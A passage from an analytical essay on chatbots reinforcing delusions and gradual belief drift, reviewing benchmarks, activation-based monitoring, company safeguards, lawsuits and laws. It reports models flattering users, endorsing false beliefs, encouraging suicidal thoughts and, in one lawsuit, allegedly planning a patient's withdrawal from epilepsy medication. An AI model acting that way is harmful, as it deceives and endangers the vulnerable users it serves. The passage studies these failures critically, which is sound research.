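Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked how far such results carry over to the product people use. They used 14 Spiral-Bench prompts to run 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Half went through the programming interface that researchers normally use. For the other half, research assistants pasted each message into the ChatGPT website by hand.

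ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much risky behaviour through the programming interface as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the difference between the two routes was smaller and went the other way. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much risky as protective behaviour through the programming interface. By October the ratio had reversed under the same model name, so a company or regulator still relying on the August score would have had a badly outdated picture.

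Averages also hid changes within a conversation. On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end. ChatGPT-5's pattern is better for someone whose delusion is growing.

The scores are also somewhat noisy, since the two human graders' ratings of individual turns correlated at only 0.41. The simulated user can behave implausibly. In one conversation, it kept typing while claiming to ride in an ambulance and then to have reached the hospital, and ChatGPT-5 responded positively. Results also depend on which characters are simulated. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users.

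### BeliefShift

Spiral-Bench covers one conversation at a time, but drift can take months. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) contains 2,400 histories of invented users, each with 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values or products. Trained writers wrote 40% of the histories, and a language model wrote the rest. From one session to the next, the user's belief may stay the same, change because of new evidence, or contradict an earlier statement. Some sessions contain no new evidence and are set up to test whether a model nudges the user.

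Human annotators score the user's beliefs after each session from −1 to 1. The model under test reads the session and estimates the same numbers. Four metrics compare the two:

- **Belief Revision Accuracy** measures how well the model follows a change caused by evidence. If a belief rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the model estimates 0.5, it scores 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.
- **Drift Coherence Score** is meant to reward a model for keeping its estimate stable when there is no new evidence.
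- **Contradiction Resolution Rate** measures how often the model acknowledges a contradiction and tries to reconcile it.
- **Evidence Sensitivity Index** is the share of evidence sessions in which the model's estimate moves, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. Shares of 80% and 30% give +0.5.

The table shows results for models that also received the five most relevant earlier sessions.

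| Model | Revision accuracy | Drift coherence | Contradiction resolution | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.81 | +0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | +0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | +0.58 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | +0.19 |

Myakala and colleagues see a trade-off between following real changes of mind and resisting drift. A model that personalises strongly, like GPT-4o, does the first well but the second poorly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet does the reverse. Access to earlier sessions improved revision accuracy by 0.09 on average but barely affected drift coherence, so they argue that better memory won't solve the problem.

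I don't think the data support a general trade-off. Across the seven models tested, the two scores tend to rise together, with GPT-4o the main exception. The formula for drift coherence is also odd. As printed, it multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's annotated belief. If the user's belief doesn't change, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score of 1, however far its own estimate moved. A model that exactly follows a change in the user's belief scores close to 0.

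BeliefShift tests whether a model can tell what a user believes, which a chatbot would need to do to notice drift. A more basic limit is that it can't show whether a chatbot causes drift. The histories were complete before the tested models saw them, so nothing a model wrote could influence the user.

### Do simulated users change their minds like people?

In an experiment with Reddit comments, Pohl and colleagues recorded 1,173 belief updates, three for each participant. They then had six language models try to reproduce each update from the same comments and a profile of the person. When the models were given the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no overall bias in either direction. Their errors for individuals were still large, averaging between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale.

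People often kept their original view, while the models changed position more often and in smaller steps. The models also chose neutral positions too often and couldn't predict which comments people found convincing, with correlations close to zero. When the models had to infer a person's starting view from demographics and personality, all six failed to reproduce the final views.

In tests with many rounds, each simulated update becomes the starting point for the next, so the simulated user moves further from anything a real person would believe. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. Researchers testing a chatbot could easily mistake it for belief drift that the chatbot caused. A detector tuned on simulated users might also learn to expect many small steps and miss a person who changes little for weeks and then changes a lot. The experiment used Reddit comments and ordinary opinions,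 so simulated delusions may have other faults.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replays real conversations instead of simulating users. It uses 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. A model is given an excerpt up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply, which a judge model scores. The program then discards that reply and continues with the original transcript up to the user's next message.

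GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of the replies in the original transcripts, most of which were also GPT-4o's. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt by the same model was likely to look better. GPT-5.4's score of 15.6% is therefore more fairly compared with 50.3%, which still shows a big improvement.

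Longer histories made replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. A test that uses only short excerpts could miss this. Unlike a test with simulated users, replay can't show how the person would have answered a better reply.

### Monitoring the chatbot's internal activity

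Some warning signs may appear in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Researchers can have a model answer questions in character, for example as a ghost, and average its activations. This average, called a persona vector, represents the character as a direction in the space of possible activations.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for 275 characters in three open models. The largest difference among the characters ran from consultants and reviewers at one end to ghosts and bards at the other, and the model's ordinary helpful manner sat close to the consultants. To get the "assistant axis", they subtracted the average activations of the role-played characters from those of the ordinary assistant. The reading for a reply is:

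reading = a·v / ‖v‖

Here a is the average of the reply's activations and v is the axis. The reading is high when the model is acting as its usual self and falls as it slips into another character. Coding and practical questions kept the reading high, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature lowered it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, the reading for Llama 3.3 70B fell steadily, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

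Such a monitor could alert a company that a chatbot is becoming less reliable, but it measures the chatbot, not the person. Nora's chatbot might have stayed in its normal helpful manner throughout, since drafting a message is a routine task. Someone writing a ghost story could lower the reading sharply without changing any of their own beliefs. Outside researchers also can't take the reading for a commercial model unless the company gives them access to the model's activations.

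### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if the problem is rare. Assume that 0.1% of users are in serious drift, that the detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity), and that it correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 100,000 users:

| | In serious drift | Not in serious drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
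| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. The detector's specificity would have to be about 99.91% for half of its alarms to be right. At 99% specificity, it would wrongly flag about 8 million of 800 million users. If it ran every week and its mistakes were independent from week to week, about 41% of unaffected users would get at least one false alarm within a year.

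These figures are assumed, and real classifiers may do worse. In the chat logs from people who had been harmed, more than a third of the flags for violent thoughts were wrong, and violent thoughts are presumably rarer among ordinary users. Running a second, equally accurate and independent detector on the 1,089 flagged users would keep 81 of the real cases and about 10 of the false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two detectors applied to the same transcript will probably make some of the same mistakes.

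A detector too unreliable to judge one person can still help compare two versions of a chatbot. Suppose a company assigns users to the versions at random, and one version doubles serious drift from 0.1% to 0.2% of users. The share of users flagged would rise from 1.089% to 1.178%. With about 220,000 users in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Large companies have enough users for this, but the comparison is valid only if the detector's false alarm rate is the same for both versions.

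### Privacy and drift that nobody reports

Detecting a trend requires long records, which are the hardest to make anonymous. Moore and colleagues used software to remove names and other identifiers from their excerpts, and eight people then checked the results by hand. The researchers limited the excerpts to 20 messages partly because they couldn't reliably anonymise longer ones, and they don't release the longer histories that revealed the effect of context.

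Mehta and colleagues plan to share yes-or-no labels for each message, but not the text. A company could similarly monitor trends by keeping the labels and deleting the conversations. But then nobody could check whether an alarm was a mistake, and a series of "delusional" labels attached to someone's account is itself sensitive. The labels would also not cover anything the person discussed with another company's chatbot.

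Asking users to report drift avoids reading their conversations, but people who drift usually think they have learned something, so they may not report it. Most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment never noticed which chatbot was sycophantic. The chat logs from delusional spirals came mostly from people who had already realised that something was wrong. Someone still in a spiral may give the chatbot top ratings instead of reporting a problem.

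A record made beforehand is more useful here than a complaint button because it doesn't depend on the person sensing a problem. If Nora had written "55%, two weeks of silence" before her first message, she could later have compared it with her 85%. She might still have decided that the chatbot had helped her see clearly. But a friend who read both notes could have asked what she had learned in between, and Nora could have cited only another quiet week and an old quarrel.

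## Safeguards in models, products and law

Few people write down their beliefs before using a chatbot, and fewer have a friend who will read what they wrote. Companies and lawmakers have therefore tried to change the feedback loop between users and chatbots, starting with model training.

Developers could give users' ratings less weight when training the next model. This would weaken the link between step 4 of the loop, in which a person whose beliefs or values have changed rates the reply, and the answers that other people get later. The main evidence for this approach is the withdrawn GPT-4o update, but OpenAI reversed several other changes at the same time, so the episode is a poor test. Ignoring ratings would also remove one of the ways a company finds out that an answer was useless.

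### Training a chatbot to disagree

Developers can also train models to reply differently. For an update to GPT-5, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies for users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and used them to train the model and track its performance. In one of its examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges that the user is frightened, states that no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a doctor or someone they trust.

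OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October. The table gives the company's results.

| Problem | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in its automated test, before and after | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 65% | 52% |
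| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | About 80% | 42% |

In the automated test for psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians found a drop of only 39%, but they compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5. I still give more weight to the clinicians, because their judgement doesn't come from software that applies the company's own guides. Their figures are rough too, since they agreed with one another on 71–77% of replies. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

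Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write in *An update on our mental health work* that Google also trains Gemini to avoid endorsing false beliefs and to separate what a user has experienced from what is objectively true. They give no figures comparing Gemini's behavior before and after this training.

Outside checks support OpenAI's claim better than Google's. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London concluded that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and recommended help. The Insider summarises their study in a Russian-language news report, *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*. *DelusionEval*, which replayed chat logs, also found a large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Gemini's result may be out of date, since a company can change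 a model within weeks.

Most of this work concerns people in serious trouble, but Anthropic has also tried to reduce sycophancy in advice more like what Nora got. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When people pushed back against its answer, the rate was 18%, twice the rate without pushback.

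Anthropic collected ways people pushed back, such as supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built invented relationship problems around them. Claude wrote two answers to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for the model. The halved rate mentioned earlier for Opus 4.7 came after training on these problems. When one person asked whether their texts were clingy, an older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the person had described throughout the conversation.

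Anthropic doesn't claim that this training caused the improvement, because other things also changed between the two models. A language model did the grading. The company focused on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total, although the rate was higher for spirituality, which is closer to the "awakenings" in some delusional spirals. Anthropic has since told the Hindustan Times article's author that Opus 4.8 is even less sycophantic. It says Opus 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, so progress may be slowing.

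### When the conversation has already drifted

A model that rarely starts flattering people may still continue flattery that is already in the transcript, because it treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. In a separate post on user wellbeing, Anthropic tested this by having its 4.5 models continue real conversations from older versions of Claude. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

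| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Simulated conversation about suicide or self-harm | 86% | 78% | Not given |
| Continuing an older conversation about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm | 91% | 73% | Not given |
| Continuing an older conversation that may have been sycophantic | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |

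In simulated conversations, all three models scored 70–85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. Yet Opus 4.5 corrected its course in only a tenth of the older conversations. That figure probably understates how often the model corrects itself when it needs to, because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations with bad replies and some may have needed no correction. Still, the gap between 91% and 10% is very large, likely because a suicidal message is a recognisable signal to change direction and a slow build-up of agreement gives no such signal.

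Haiku 4.5 did best on the last test because Anthropic had trained it to push back more. In testing, users sometimes found this excessive, and the company made Opus 4.5 push back less. Anthropic describes the result as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that the safeguards in its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced that new training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. A model that already answers safely 95% of the time has no room for 50% more safe answers, so the second test must have been much harder. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20%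 to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and only the second would be reassuring.

### Breaks, memory and fresh sessions

OpenAI has added break reminders, which act between rounds, to long sessions, but it didn't report any effect on what users believe. A break gives someone time to sleep or phone a friend. But when they return, all of the chatbot's earlier agreement is still in its context. Nora's three rounds might have taken only ten minutes, too short for a reminder to appear.

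Starting a fresh session, or limiting what the chatbot remembers, removes that earlier agreement. Allan Brooks got his first clear answer from Gemini in a new chat, and in *DelusionEval* extra history made replies to suicidal users worse. But the user has to explain everything again, and a fresh session doesn't change what the user already believes. If Nora opens one and writes that her friend has been avoiding her, the new conversation starts from the belief that the old one strengthened.

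Deleting the history can also remove warning signs. A question about medicine doses may look harmless unless the chatbot has a record that the same person talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier risks that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In tests that ran across several conversations, the summaries and related training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations.

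The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may extend the method to biology and computer security, but doesn't mention delusions or ordinary false beliefs. A similar summary might help with drift if it recorded that Nora had started with a guess. But the company would then have to track people's ordinary opinions, which is far more intrusive than tracking threats to life.

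### A second model, or a person

A chatbot can switch to a second model when the first might do harm. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, describing a system that OpenAI began testing in September 2025. When a conversation turns sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT may use a different model for that message, and it tells users which model is active only if they ask.

This changes step 2, but the replacement model may accept the same assumptions because it reads the same transcript, including the user's story and the replies that confirmed it. A reviewing model also misses faults it cannot recognise, as Williams and colleagues found when they filtered their training data.

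Referring users to a person can affect step 3, in which they decide what to believe, because it brings in someone whose views the chatbot didn't shape. On Claude's website, a small model checks for signs of suicidal thoughts and, when it finds them, displays a banner with helplines from a network covering more than 170 countries. Google has designed a one-touch link to a crisis line that stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that people at OpenAI review cases involving possible harm to others.

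All these referrals start with a crisis, but Nora needs someone much easier to reach, such as her friend or another person who knows them both. OpenAI's published rules for its models now come closer to meeting that need. They ask models to respect users' real-world relationships and to avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. The figures for emotional reliance are the closest evidence that the first rule works, but they measure what the model writes, not whether users contact their friends.

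### Why a warning may not be enough

Warnings also act on step 3. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that the bot might flatter them spiralled less often, but some still did. Warnings may help real people less, since Torres and Brooks both suspected flattery and continued anyway.

A general warning also doesn't show people which replies to doubt, and people watching for bias may distrust the wrong chatbot, as they did in the experiments on political attitudes. A specific statement would probably help more. For example, Nora's chatbot could have told her in its first reply that it had heard only her side and couldn't know why her friend was silent.

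Training people to use chatbots might work better than warning them. In Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment, chatbot use damaged the beliefs of frequent users less. This may reflect practice, but people with better judgement may equally be the ones who use chatbots more. Training also takes time, and people in a spiral are the least likely to think they need it.

### What safeguards take away

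All these measures affect people who were never in danger. Adults are entitled to hold unusual beliefs and to seek comfort. A company that decides which beliefs need correcting has a lot of power over what people think, and its staff can be wrong about religion, politics or somebody's marriage. Many people would also find it insulting to mention an ordinary bad day to a chatbot and get a helpline number in reply.

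For some users, the chatbot is the only support available. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. In the American Psychological Association's survey, many psychologists said that patients had positive conversations with chatbots and used them to reinforce healthy ways of coping. If a safeguard makes the chatbot colder or ends the conversation, these people lose that help, and a crisis line can't replace it for someone who is lonely every evening.

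OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users protested that it restored the model for paying users within days. The protests showed how much some users valued GPT-4o's manner. Turley's statement the following month about switching models was also a response to what he called "strong reactions" from users. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* dates GPT-4o's final removal from the consumer app to 13 February 2026.

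Those protests are evidence of a loss, but not that GPT-4o was good for the people who protested, since a chatbot that changes someone's beliefs or attachments can produce that loyalty too. The objection from autonomy seems to me much stronger for tone than for facts. People can reasonably choose a warm chatbot or a blunt one, but hardly anyone knowingly chooses to be told that a false discovery is real. However, tone and accuracy are hard to separate in practice. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, the models made more errors.

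False alarms can do less harm if the response depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. If only 8% of alarms are right, as in the earlier calculation for a rare problem, calling the police after each one would be terrible. Having the chatbot ask what else might explain a friend's silence does almost no harm, even when the alarm is false.

Companies also have money at stake, which is a reason not to leave every safeguard to them. Vaile Wright, of the American Psychological Association, told the *Wall Street Journal* that first-person pronouns and follow-up questions help make chatbots compelling, and that changing such features would go against the business model.

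### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, a group of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* lists the signatories, who came from states and territories led by both parties. The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, especially giving too much weight to thumbs-up ratings. They requested 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026.

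Unlike most of the product safeguards, several of the requests would address gradual drift. The companies were asked to train the people who rate answers to recognise sycophancy, test models for it before release, allow independent audits, recall a product if they couldn't stop dangerous outputs, and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. Other requests concerned children, or when to report threats and self-harm.

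Some of the letter's requests would be hard to carry out as written. The letter defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which covers every factual mistake a chatbot makes. It also asks companies to promptly notify people who have been exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. If a company applied that definition broadly, users would get so many notices that they'd stop reading them.

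Gizmodo explains that a joint letter like this has no legal force. It does create a record that the companies were warned, which can strengthen a later lawsuit.

### The lawsuits

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed them and that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases that include claims about reinforced delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Allan Brooks's suit among them.

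The number of lawsuits has since grown. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, counted about two dozen in July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted at least 50. The litigation could last for years. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

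Some of these cases concern slow change. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two suits from October 2026, in which Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they developed psychosis. In another suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, say GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medicine over about 25 days. The Insider reports that she told the chatbot she was anxious about this at least 158 times. Her parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's rules treat copyright as a firm limit but give less authority to guidance on medical advice. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and noted that it has since discontinued the model. No court has ruled on these claims.

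A person who sues must normally show an injury and that the product caused it. Showing the cause requires estimating what would have happened without the chatbot, which is especially hard when the change took months. These requirements also leave out people like Nora. Losing a friend after a few bad conversations is a real loss, but it's unlikely to support a product liability case.

State governments can avoid part of this problem by suing over deception, because such a case can focus on what a company told the public, without tracing one person's beliefs over a year. In October 2026 at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They say the company misled people about its safety testing, and that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and pretends to be compassionate. OpenAI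 replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Some of the alleged incidents may predate the version for teenagers it released in August.

### What the laws require

Legislators have mostly written rules for crises and for people who might mistake a chatbot for a human. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in January 2026. China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect in July 2026. For China, the table describes the draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025.

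| Law | Main requirements | Does it reach gradual drift? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Tell users at the start, and every three hours of continued use, that they aren't talking to a human. | Hardly. The reminders don't concern what the chatbot says. |
| California | Keep a protocol for suicide and self-harm. Disclose that the chatbot is AI where people could be misled. Remind known minors to take a break every three hours. | Hardly, for the same reason. |
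| China (draft) | Assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. Remind users to pause after two hours. Don't make psychological control or addiction a design goal. | Partly. Dependence builds up slowly, and the draft also covers manipulation into unreasonable decisions. |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Don't use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. | In principle, if the change leads to a harmful decision. |

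The two American laws could help someone in immediate danger, and California also lets people sue if a violation injures them. But neither state's law restricts sycophancy towards adults, so a chatbot could meet every requirement in the New York row and still agree with each of Nora's suspicions. Reminding her that she is talking to software may not help much either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that advice came from an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

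The Chinese approach covers more of the feedback loop between user and system, but it reduces users' privacy. To assess dependence, a company has to keep monitoring how users feel and how often they return. A government that controls what its citizens may read could also use this monitoring for purposes unrelated to their wellbeing.

The European ban has applied since February 2025, whatever the user's age and whether or not they are in crisis. It covers techniques that distort behaviour, even if that wasn't the objective, and the Act's introductory text mentions harms that accumulate over time. But the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A company whose chatbot learned from users' ratings to agree with them could argue that nobody intended any manipulation. A regulator would also have to show that the chatbot appreciably impaired someone's ability to make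 an informed decision, and that the person then did something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Chat logs alone couldn't show this for drift over many conversations.
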